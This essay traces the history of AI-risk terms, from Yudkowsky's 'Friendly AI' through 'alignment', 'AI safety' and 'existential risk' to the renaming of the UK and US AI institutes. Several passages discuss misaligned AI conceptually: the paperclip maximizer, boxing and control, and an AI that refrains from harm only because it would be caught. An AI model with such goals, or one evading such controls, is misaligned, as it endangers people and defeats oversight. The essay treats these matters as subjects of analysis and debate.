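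The LessWrong Wiki's volunteer editors worked out a fuller definition, but had some trouble with the same point. They first defined an Unfriendly AI as one that could do great harm to humanity and whose goals were "opposed" to ours. In the corrected version, the AI's goals must make the harm useful to it, but they needn't be antagonistic.

The editors' example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It isn't hostile to people, but it could turn the atoms in their bodies, farms and cities into paperclips.

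Yudkowsky was still using the phrase "Unfriendly AI" in March 2016, when he listed his premises for the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan's reply (2016) includes Yudkowsky's example of a paperclip maximizer that doesn't hate you, but for which leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. Caplan agreed with the plainest part of the first premise, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest too full of jargon to be sure whether he agreed.

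The wiki's editors took longer to decide whether every AI that isn't Friendly is unfriendly. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence*, one contributor suggested merging the two pages because only "a negation" separated the concepts. In an early version of the Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, preserved in its edit history, any AGI that isn't friendly counts as Unfriendly. The entry also allowed for an Unfriendly AI that would be no fun but would pose no threat, until another edit removed that phrase.

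The LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence* later made exceptions. It requires a Friendly AI to be a superintelligence, so an AI of about human ability is neither Friendly nor Unfriendly. An "oracle", which only answers questions, may also be neither, because the good or harm it does can depend on who is asking. The page proposed "Proto-Friendly AI" for an AI that might be dangerous now but is on course to rewrite itself into a Friendly one, since either plain label would ignore that change.

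In *Friendly AI*, a later entry on the same site, Yudkowsky calls the phrase an "old term". He defines an unFriendly AI as one that specifically isn't aiming at humane objectives. A rock is therefore neither Friendly nor unFriendly, and neither is a genie that considers only short-term objectives. According to a note on the Alignment Forum, the switch to "AI alignment" began around 2015.

Under these definitions, many AIs are neither friendly nor unfriendly. By the wiki's account, these include everything short of superintelligence, and so presumably every AI system on sale in 2026. The definitions also differ on what counts as unfriendly. In 2001 Yudkowsky counted most AIs that kill a human being as unFriendly, but the wiki's editors reserved the word for an AI that could do great harm to humanity.

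Once "unfriendly" included AI that was indifferent to people, those who wanted to discuss deliberately cruel AI needed another word. In the LessWrong thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, one commenter had privately been using "sAI", for sadistic AI, and switched to another participant's term, "eAI". The commenter thought an unfriendly AI would almost certainly cause human extinction, but tentatively held that trying to build a Friendly AI was more likely to produce a cruel one than ordinary AGI research. This was presumably because a machine with a slightly wrong interest in people could do worse things to them than a machine with no interest in them. If so, trying to build a Friendly AI and narrowly failing could be worse than not trying.

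### Why anyone would choose these words

The best argument for the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" is that they identify the machine's goals as the source of danger. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine a visit from extraterrestrials far more intelligent than we are. Our future would then depend on their goals, and the same would be true if we built such beings ourselves.

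People often predict what an AI will do from what it could do, without asking about its goals. Yudkowsky called this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so someone concludes that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument that we shouldn't build AI because it could wipe us out and the argument that we should because it could cure diseases both skip the question of goals. That question is harder to skip if we start by asking whether an AI is friendly.

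Thinking about goals also helps answer a standard objection, that a clever enough machine could rewrite its own code to remove any constraint. Yudkowsky replied that the ability to change your motives doesn't give you a motive to change them. He wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he prefers that other people not die. The objection is serious if the plan is to confine a machine that wants to get out, but much weaker if the machine already wants what we want. The machine might still alter its goals by mistake. Yudkowsky only sketched an answer to that problem, in which the AI would check its changes by formal proof, as engineers do with computer chip designs.

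Yudkowsky dismissed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics for a related reason. The laws forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey their orders. He saw them as a way to control an unFriendly will, and thought the task was instead to create "a Friendly will".

A second advantage is that "Friendly AI" sets a positive goal, whereas people who work on existential risk succeed when no catastrophe happens. Friendly means more than safe, since a rock is perfectly safe but isn't Friendly. The goal also wouldn't make sense for a danger like an asteroid, which nobody can make friendly. *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the 2001 document, says AI is unique among very powerful technologies because its makers can give it a conscience.

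The goal also differs from progress in AI in general. Faster computers make it easier for programmers to build an AI by brute force without really understanding what they are doing, but they don't help make it Friendly. Someone who thinks only in terms of "AI research" could easily assume that faster computers help with both.

Friendliness also requires more than obedience. Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. If you give him box A, you have obeyed him without helping him. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts what we want an AI to do with what we tell it to do. If a dictator were giving the orders, a perfectly obedient superintelligence would help him enslave everyone else, but a Friendly one would refuse, because under the 2001 definition it must not hurt other people on his behalf.

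Such a machine might overrule us for our own good, and Yudkowsky had the same worry about people. He thought that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, because people are bad at working out what others would really want and too ready to interfere in their lives. But he thought that "different precautions apply" to genies, and that giving Fred a genie that will grant a dangerous wish once he orders it to stop arguing is hardly better than shooting him.

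Yudkowsky later noted that "Friendly AI" has mild connotations of self-sovereignty, meaning a machine that largely runs itself, because that was the scenario he originally had in mind. People who would prefer a powerful tool with an off switch may not want such a machine, even if it is friendly.

In 2026, one reader of a post about the history of the term "AI safety" commented that "friendliness" remains the best term and the best concept, and called this an unpopular opinion. The reader argued from the point of view of an ant, which doesn't need a theory of how closely a far more powerful being's goals match its own, so long as the being is friendly to ants. The reader thought it would be delusional for the ant to call any human "safe", because the difference in power is so great. The reader also liked that "friendliness" suggests a conscious choice to be benevolent, which is part of the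 word's ordinary meaning but isn't required by Yudkowsky's definition.

### Too soft, too hostile and hard to say aloud

"Friendly" is a term of art, the LessWrong Wiki explains, though many people will hear sentiment in it. The wiki adds that such an AI needn't be personable, fun to be with, or even sentient.

A definition probably can't stop readers from associating "friendly" with human friendliness. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment in which people insisted that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they put him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. They made the same mistake, though less strongly. Yudkowsky concluded that people picture an AI as human-like even when they consciously believe that it isn't.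 If he was right, a name taken from human relationships was an odd choice, especially since in 2001 he had called AIs "ve" instead of "he" or "she" to avoid implying that they had human minds.

A system can also be friendly in one of these senses but not the other. A chatbot that remembers your birthday and praises your poems is friendly in the ordinary sense, regardless of what it might do if it had far more power.

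The name probably didn't help with scientists either. Yudkowsky knew that the subject already sounded strange to AI researchers. After the field's past embarrassments, it took some daring to discuss human-level AI in public at all, and he ranked Friendly AI as two levels more daring. There seems to be no evidence on how much the name, rather than the idea, made the subject sound strange.

"Unfriendly" is misleading because it suggests malice, as the wiki editors' first attempt at a definition shows. It is also too mild, since people usually use the word for someone who is rude, and the paperclip maximizer kills everybody. The usual reply is to tell the paperclip story, which clears up both misunderstandings in about a minute. But somebody has to tell it to each new listener, and it is too long for a newspaper headline.

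The capital letter in "Friendly" was supposed to separate the technical sense from the everyday one, but listeners can't hear it and readers can't distinguish the two senses at the start of a sentence. Early writers used the spelling "unFriendly" to make the distinction visible there. The wiki's editors went back and forth over that spelling and ended up with "Unfriendly". The abbreviations FAI and UFAI make the distinction audible, but they mean nothing to outsiders and so lose the main advantage of an everyday word.

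Even insiders disagreed about what "Friendly AI", with a capital F, meant. ChrisHallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, was puzzled by Luke Muehlhauser's remark that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The Singularity Institute's website defined it as AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, which is a coherent idea. The 2008 chapter's "specified motivations" couldn't be the whole definition, since somebody might specify bad ones. A paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used the term for low-risk designs. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used it for an AI with a stable, desirable utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes so that the AI can pursue the highest-scoring ones.

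ChrisHallquist worried that people would confuse the broad meaning of "Friendly AI", an AI that is beneficial, with the narrow one, an AI with a certain kind of utility function. Everyone wants beneficial AI, so a writer who mixes the two meanings can seem to have argued for a particular design when he has shown only that AI should be beneficial.

In the comments on ChrisHallquist's post, Muehlhauser explained what he had meant. Even though the website's definition sounds harmless, Friendly AI would be impossible if the only beneficial superintelligence were one that follows something like humanity's extrapolated volition, and if nobody could ever make sense of combining human values in this way. Armstrong replied that he had written "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to get an AI we would survive, and that "all the nice stuff is easy to add on after that". This view is close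 to the opposite of treating Friendliness as an ambitious positive goal.

A commenter called PhilGoetz was harsher, claiming that the term was meant to make people agree that Friendly AI is good before they know what it means. Another commenter, fubarobfusco, defended the vagueness, arguing that anyone who knew in full detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have its source code, but that you can want a fast way to sort a list before anyone has invented one. PhilGoetz replied that the term then describes what we would like from the algorithm, not the algorithm itself. He seems right, and Yudkowsky had said roughly the same in 2001. PhilGoetz offered no evidence about anyone's motives, but hardly anyone would say they were against friendly AI, so the term does make it easy to agree before knowing what it means.

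*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, by the editors of The New Atlantis, made a related complaint from outside the field. It called most Friendly AI theorists' apparent ignorance of two thousand years of ethics "frankly astonishing" and pointed out that those centuries of argument had produced little agreement. Extrapolated volition partly addresses this problem, because programmers don't have to choose an ethical system themselves. But they still have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how, which are also old ethical questions.

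### "Friendly Advice?"

In 2012 the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses* included a version of Yudkowsky's chapter under the title "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", followed by "Friendly Advice?", a short commentary by the philosopher Colin Allen. Allen complained that the name "friendly AI" had too little substance behind it, though he did not object to the name itself.

Allen took the advice in Yudkowsky's chapter to be to choose a powerful enough optimization process, give it an appropriate target and avoid technical and philosophical failure. He couldn't fault this, but thought it about as practical as telling a stockbroker to buy low and sell high. He was no more impressed by the chapter's main example of technical failure, in which the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because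 the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without were taken on sunny days. Allen remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier, and Yudkowsky conceded in a note that it might never have happened.

Allen's more serious objection was that engineers don't start with a target alone. They adapt the machines they have and go through rounds of testing and refinement. He found no answer in the chapter to where someone who hoped to program a Friendly AI should begin. The chapter cited nothing more recent than 2004 and had readers "flash forward" to a superhumanly intelligent AI without explaining how anyone would build one.

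The danger might also depend on how advanced AI is developed. An AI that reasons explicitly from the top down could fail in different ways from one whose behaviour emerges from the bottom up. A superintelligence that grew out of self-driving cars might pose different risks from one that grew out of military robots.

Yudkowsky deliberately chose a label that left the design open, and it is reasonable to name an outcome before anyone knows how to achieve it. That defence was stronger in 2001 than it is now. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that companies train on enormous amounts of data, so researchers who want to know what goals an AI will end up with can study a particular kind of machine. Calling the result they hope for "Friendly" won't help them work out which kinds of training produce it.

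## The case for "AI safety" and "AI alignment"

The name "Friendly AI" was hard to use in a grant proposal. When well-known computer scientists began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI in public around 2014, they and the staff of MIRI wanted a name that sounded more like engineering. Within a few years most of them were using "AI alignment" or "AI safety". Neither name refers to extinction or shows that the subject developed among transhumanists.

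### How "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI"

The word came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. The textbook's 2009 edition had already explained the intelligence explosion, cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and discussed friendly AI by name.

According to a MIRI staff member's later account, by 2014 both Russell and MIRI wanted to replace the term "the Friendly AI problem", and neither liked Bostrom's name for it, "the control problem". Russell suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both started using it in public. Nate Soares, a colleague of the staff member, said after a quick read that this account didn't quite match his own recollections. Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, but few people cited it, and it isn't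 clear whether Russell had it in mind.

MIRI wanted a neutral word because "Friendliness" made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values. Yudkowsky had defined Friendliness by behaviour, so it was supposed to cover anything that led a powerful AI to behave well, including limits on its abilities and "boxing", which means cutting it off from the outside world. "Control" was vague enough to cover all of this, but it could sound adversarial, as though the AI were already heading in the wrong direction and its builders had to force it back.

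In November 2014, Russell gave a mathematical reason for concern. Suppose a machine optimises a function of n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them, with k < n. The machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because the objective puts no limit on them. A self-driving car whose objective includes only journey time will take corners as fast as its tyres allow, even if this injures the passengers. Russell concluded that AI researchers should change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He thought this should be as much a part of AI as containment is of nuclear fusion research.

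In an essay for the website Edge, Russell distinguished between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. AI researchers had worked hard on the first and treated the machine's objective as someone else's responsibility. If the objective was bad, they said this wasn't the AI system's fault. Russell asked why not, since we would blame a person who behaved that way.

In the essay, he calls the decisions of a paperclip maximizer "just plain dumb", however brilliant its inventions, and says that misaligned values in a sufficiently capable machine could end our species. But he also says that household robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values, and that this is a much more immediate reason to do the research. One method he suggests is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. For example, a robot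 that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns to help its owner get coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

Much of this would have been familiar to readers of *Creating Friendly AI*. Russell wanted the machine to start out very unsure of what people value and to consult them at length before doing anything serious, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should treat its goals as guesses. But Russell explained the problem with everyday examples, such as a robot that makes coffee, which could attract engineers who would never have gone to a talk about the end of the world.

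Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) chose an even blander name in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They recommended research that would maximise the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", a mild phrase that could cover anything from a minor car accident to human extinction.

### Aligned with what?

Russell and MIRI had agreed on a term but meant different things by it. Russell wanted machines to have good goals and defer to people, while MIRI wanted good results from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked. According to the MIRI staff member, the two sides had always understood "Friendly AI" differently and carried that disagreement over into the new term.

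MIRI's own usage also changed. Its research agenda of December 2014 called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or just "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". By July 2016, MIRI was using "aligned" as shorthand for "aligned with the interests of the operators", presumably a much smaller group than humanity. In practice, its staff came to mean something like "aimable". A favourite test problem was to have an AI produce two strawberries identical down to the cells, without causing anything weird or disruptive on the way. This goal requires no theory of ethics, but the problem still contains most of what MIRI found difficult. Deep learning had produced systems that were hard to analyse, progress was fast, and an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes no longer looked like a realistic first project.

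Many researchers now use a definition of alignment that Paul Christiano published in April 2018. He calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He compares A to a human assistant who is doing their best. An assistant who buys apples because they believe H likes them is still aligned if H turns out to prefer oranges. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. An aligned AI might also make other mistakes, such as misreading an instruction, failing to foresee a side effect, or unintentionally building a dangerous new AI.

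Christiano had previously called his subject "AI control" and changed the name after people objected to it. He noted that the terms differ slightly in meaning, since control is about coping with an AI that might want something different from its operator, while alignment is about making sure that it doesn't. A very secure box would therefore help with control but wouldn't make the AI aligned.

One critic thought Christiano's definition, often called "intent alignment", left out too much. An AI might try to do what we want and still not help us work out what we should want, or protect us from other AIs that manipulate our values. The critic thought these problems were urgent and felt that anyone who used "alignment" in Christiano's sense was conceding that they weren't. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't implicitly set priorities. But he thought the broadest alternative, in which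 alignment covers whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, was "extremely bad". Nearly everyone who works on AI, including those who make it more capable, believes their work helps it turn out well, so they could all say they were working on alignment. He has a good point, because funders and students couldn't use such a broad term to decide what to look for.

People also disagree about whether an AI has to mean well to count as aligned. In one online discussion, a commenter thought it "sad" to use the word for an AI that might want to murder us all but has worked out that it wouldn't get away with it. Someone from MIRI replied that when we hear that Russia and China are aligned, we don't assume that either cares about the other as much as it cares about itself. This is a fair description of ordinary English, but customers who read that a new model is very aligned would probably be surprised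 to learn that the word doesn't have to imply good intentions.

The word spread anyway. A regular newsletter began using it in April 2018, the Alignment Forum opened that July, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted the term. Russell himself moved away from it and went back to "the problem of control", one of the names he is supposed to have disliked, for the subtitle of his 2019 book.

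### A polite word for extinction

"AI safety" became the usual name a little earlier. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director at the British government's AI safety institute, wrote two posts in 2026 on how both terms have changed. He dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and thinks it was an attempt to make work on existential risk respectable by broadening it to include problems like stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

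*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) did more than any other paper to establish the broad meaning of "AI safety". It covers "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from the poor design of real AI systems, whether or not that behaviour could kill everyone. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) credit it with setting the field's early technical agenda.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes at length from a 2020 podcast in which Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley and Krueger's co-author on the ARCHES report, said that people who cared about extinction "would use AI safety as a euphemism". Critch wasn't sure that this had been a mistake. He said it was hard to talk about negative outcomes from AI at all before 2018, and he called it "a huge accomplishment" to have made talk of safety normal.

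But the euphemism led people to say some odd things. Critch had often heard that "self driving car navigation is not really AI safety". He wondered what AI safety could be if it didn't include stopping AI-driven cars from crashing. The speakers presumably meant that steering a car has little to do with preventing human extinction, but they had stopped saying so directly.

### What the neutral names made possible

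One argument for these names is that a wide range of people now use them. A researcher who regards talk of extinction as science fiction can publish on alignment or safety, and some of the results may help people who worry about extinction. The work also connects to existing fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that much technical AI safety resembles ordinary safety engineering, in which people identify hazards, estimate their likelihood and try to reduce them. An engineer used to asking how a chemical plant might fail can ask the same about a chatbot.

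The names also suited business. In 2014 one LessWrong reader imagined a company whose stock-trading software rewrites itself. The company would have little use for an institute concerned with friendly AI, but it might pay for proof that the rewritten software would still trade for profit. The reader pointed out that the research could be much the same in both cases.

Something like this did happen, though with chatbots. As Krueger tells it in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the turning point was GPT-3, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text from the internet, so it didn't follow instructions. You could still get it to translate, though. If you typed a list of English fruits with their French names and stopped after "apple", it would probably add "pomme". The ability was already there, and alignment techniques turned it into a product that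 people could use without such tricks. Other AI researchers had long dismissed the problems that worried Krueger and his colleagues as nonsense, but very suddenly those problems became central to the field.

This is probably the best evidence that a neutral name was worth having, although it doesn't show how much the name contributed. Companies needed chatbots that follow instructions and would have solved that problem whatever it was called. The word "alignment" let them describe the solution in the same terms as the older worry, which would have been harder with "Friendly AI" or "existential risk".

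### The price

The same success changed the meaning of "alignment". AI researchers began to use it for getting language models to do what we want. Krueger distinguishes this from getting them to *want* to do what we want. A model can fail to do what we want just because it doesn't know how.

He lists several ways the word now makes the situation look better than it is. One is that people who say their AI is aligned rarely make clear whether they can tell if it is. Developers shape a model's goals through trial and error, much as you train a dog with treats, rather than programming them line by line, and it is hard to find out afterwards what goals the model ended up with. Krueger calls this "the assurance problem" and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. In his view, a company that calls its model aligned means only that the people who work there think it is.

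The word also suggests a yes-or-no property, but every existing model misbehaves sometimes. Krueger would rather ask how aligned is aligned enough, which he says nobody knows. The answer depends on the job. A translation app only has to translate what we give it, but an agent that acts on its own initiative, with wide powers we might not be able to take back, would have to share our values much more closely. We may learn little about aligning that agent from techniques that work on a translation app, and even less about aligning a superintelligence designed by other AIs.

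Finally, people who talk about "solving alignment" often assume that everything else will then go well. Krueger points out that somebody still has to decide whose intentions or values the AI will serve. AIs might be perfectly aligned with companies that care about profit, or with a small group that wants to seize power.

Critch had made a similar argument using pollution. Nobody wants a polluted atmosphere, but people still drive to work, because each driver gets the whole benefit of the journey and only a tiny share of the harm. If millions of AI systems each serve their own user faithfully, their combined effect could still be a disaster that none of the users wanted. Critch thought existential catastrophe was more likely to happen this way than through a failure to align any single system. He even worried that success with single systems would leave less time to prevent this, since a company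 can't sell a powerful AI until it does what the customer wants.

The word "alignment" did not cause all of these problems. Yudkowsky was already describing the assurance problem in 2006, when he worried about researchers who were too sure their AI was friendly. The question of whose values to use is older than any of the names. But "aligned", unlike "friendly", sounds like something that can be checked, as a mechanic checks the wheels of a car.

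The two neutral names have also swapped connotations. In his 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on reducing existential risk, and that "AI alignment" was now more popular and more specific to that risk. By 2026, a researcher could tell him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. When people worried about existential risk adopt a term, it seems to become respectable and then lose the meaning they chose it for.

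### Trying to get the narrow meaning back

Critch's solution was to add the adjective "existential". Existential safety differs from everyday safety in scale, but he thought the two had something in common. Car safety means that the car doesn't crash, and existential safety means that "humanity doesn't crash". In both cases, the aim is to stay within a set of acceptable states.

He wanted the separate name because solving the everyday problems might not be enough. Ordinary safety work tries to prevent acute harm, which happens at a particular place and time. Many of the ways to destroy a civilisation would take years and involve many people and machines. In 2020 Critch and Krueger believed that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk. Some of the safety problems of the day might turn out to matter for existential safety, and so might other problems that nobody classed as safety.

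The adjective "existential" is also ambiguous. Critch uses it only for extinction, because people can agree more easily on what extinction is than on which other futures would be as bad. He prefers to call the risks of those other futures "societal-scale risks". Burden and his co-authors define AI existential safety more broadly, by moral significance, so their definition could cover a permanent dictatorship, which Critch's would not. Listeners also tend to drop the adjective. One forum user complained that "AI existential safety" quickly gets shortened to "AI safety", which can also refer to the safety of self-driving cars.

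The name "AGI safety" narrows the subject to artificial general intelligence, which excludes today's cars. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used the name when he introduced the field in 2020. Harding and Kirk-Giannini took him to be talking about the same field as everyone else and saying that its real concern is future catastrophe. The name still includes the word "safety", which some of the people most worried about AI dislike because an AI that does nothing is perfectly safe. They want an AI that is powerful enough to be useful and doesn't kill anyone.

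Yudkowsky has used "safe" in a sense that few outsiders would guess. He counts an AGI as safe if the chance that its release will kill more than a billion people is at most 50%. His reasoning is that a team able to get the risk of a really powerful AI below 50% must understand it well enough to get the risk far lower. That may be true, but a company that advertised a product as safe in this sense would be misleading its customers.

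Yudkowsky and others have used the half-joking name "AI notkilleveryoneism" online. It is the only name in this family that nobody could mistake for work on self-driving cars, but also the only one that a university would never give to a department or research center. It has none of the advantages that the neutral names had gained, and most people who use it probably know that.

### Should "safety" mean all harm?

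Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrowing is a mistake. They defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Under this definition, AI safety includes work on biased algorithms and leaks of private data as well as work on extinction.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many AI safety researchers would probably accept this definition if they saw it, but that people in the field often talk and act as though it were false. One example they give is Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which first defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, and then adds that it is "particularly concerned with existential risks". They call the narrower view the Catastrophic Conception and trace it back as far as the phrase "AI safety" itself. This fits Critch's account,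 in which the phrase began as a euphemism for preventing extinction. If that account is right, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are in effect asking the field to use the phrase in its literal sense.

They also reject the Engineering Conception, which defines AI safety by its methods, as a branch of safety engineering. This definition would exclude Bostrom's theoretical work in *Superintelligence* and proposals to license large AI models, since neither uses an engineer's methods.

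Their case rests on two things a concept of AI safety should do. First, it should explain why the research that everyone already counts as AI safety belongs together. Philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, and programmers write software to detect unusual inputs. Both are trying to prevent harm, though the connection isn't obvious at first. Second, the concept should help to reduce harm in practice. A field's name affects who gets funding and whom politicians consult, so a narrow definition can exclude people who would be useful.

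The definition does exclude some AI research. Research on whether an algorithm has any legitimate authority over people falls outside it, because a decision can be illegitimate without doing harm. So does research on how AI could improve political representation, which is about doing good rather than preventing harm.

The argument about existing research is convincing. The practical argument is less certain, because it depends on what happens when the field grows. If extinction is as bad as Bostrom thinks and few people work on preventing it, a broad field might leave that work with a smaller share of the money and attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say their argument applies to any attempt to create a separate discipline for existential risk from AI, whatever its name. But someone can accept their definition of AI safety and still want a word for the part that deals with extinction, just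 as cardiology is the word for the part of medicine that deals with the heart.

### What governments did with the word

While researchers argued over what "safety" should include, two governments removed the word from the names of their institutes. Krueger thinks the Trump administration and technology companies linked the word to "wokeness" so they could dismiss other worries, from unemployment to extinction. He adds that this was easier because much early safety work on chatbots was about racial and gender bias.

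Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the team had "always focussed on" serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the new name reflected this better. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

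The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said other parts of his department were dealing with those. It is unclear how much of a change this was. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* treated the change as a real loss and quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Even if Hogarth was right about the past, the announcement made it less likely that the institute would take up bias in future.

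The worry about AI itself remained. In both the statement and the letter, Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report that the risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and he said the country must not ignore this. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the institute moved away from the Safety Conception and some way towards the Catastrophic one when it gave up the word "safety". The fit isn't perfect, since fraud is a crime but not a catastrophe.

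The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. A year earlier, the institute had described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI".

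CAISI kept the job of testing AI models under voluntary agreements with companies, but the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An existential catastrophe is hard to demonstrate in advance. CAISI's list of tasks mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and it has nothing like Kyle's passage about risks from the models themselves. CAISI also gained some duties that have little to do with safety under any definition, such as resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Carvao (2025), writing a month later, saw the new name as marking a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness, and the list of tasks supports that reading.

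That name lasted little more than a year. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The US government's term for AI in general is now almost identical to "superintelligence", the word Bostrom used for a mind far beyond any human's.

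Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), another version of the same Associated Press story, adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Both headlines still call it a center for AI safety.

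## Two objections to "existential risk": too vague, and too narrow

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that the milder wording had failed because politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry, one that might protect established companies from newcomers.

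Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers in Switzerland and Germany, described the same bill's framing as "distinctly alarmist" in their review article *AI going rogue?*. They objected that the bill would have held companies responsible for harm from "AI models so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Some critics find the term "existential risk" too vague, an abstract way to avoid saying that everyone might die. Others, many of them in AI ethics, think it is too narrow and draws attention to a few hypothetical disasters and away from people whom AI is already hurting.

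### Saying that everyone will die

The best-known use of the plainer word, "extinction", is in the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. The statement reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement. He said that human extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his career, and that researchers feared talking about it would hurt their careers. The statement's preamble gives a milder version of this reason, that it can be hard to "voice concerns about some of advanced AI's most severe risks". The organisers also wanted worried experts to see how many others shared their concern. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I.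 Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message.

They probably wrote "extinction" instead of "existential risk" so that outsiders would understand. The announcement for effective altruists, *Statement on AI Extinction*, uses the insiders' abbreviation "AI x-risk". Roose then returned to jargon in the first sentence of his *New York Times* article, writing that AI might pose "an existential threat to humanity".

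The plain word "extinction" didn't prevent misunderstanding, even among the people who signed. The headlines surprised Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert who had signed. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he doesn't think AI could drive humanity extinct. He thinks it poses a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no reason to panic, and he had thought the statement said the same. "Extinction" is clear enough by itself, but the comparison in the rest of the sentence let him read it as something milder.

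Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) are harder to misread. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and that they "do not mean that as hyperbole."

The statement and the book both avoid the word "existential", but they make very different claims. A "risk of extinction" can be 1% or 90%, so people who disagree about the odds can sign the same statement. The book's title doesn't allow for that range. When the blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten was giving out grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He writes in his *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Someone that uncertain could honestly sign the statement without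 being able to endorse the book's title.

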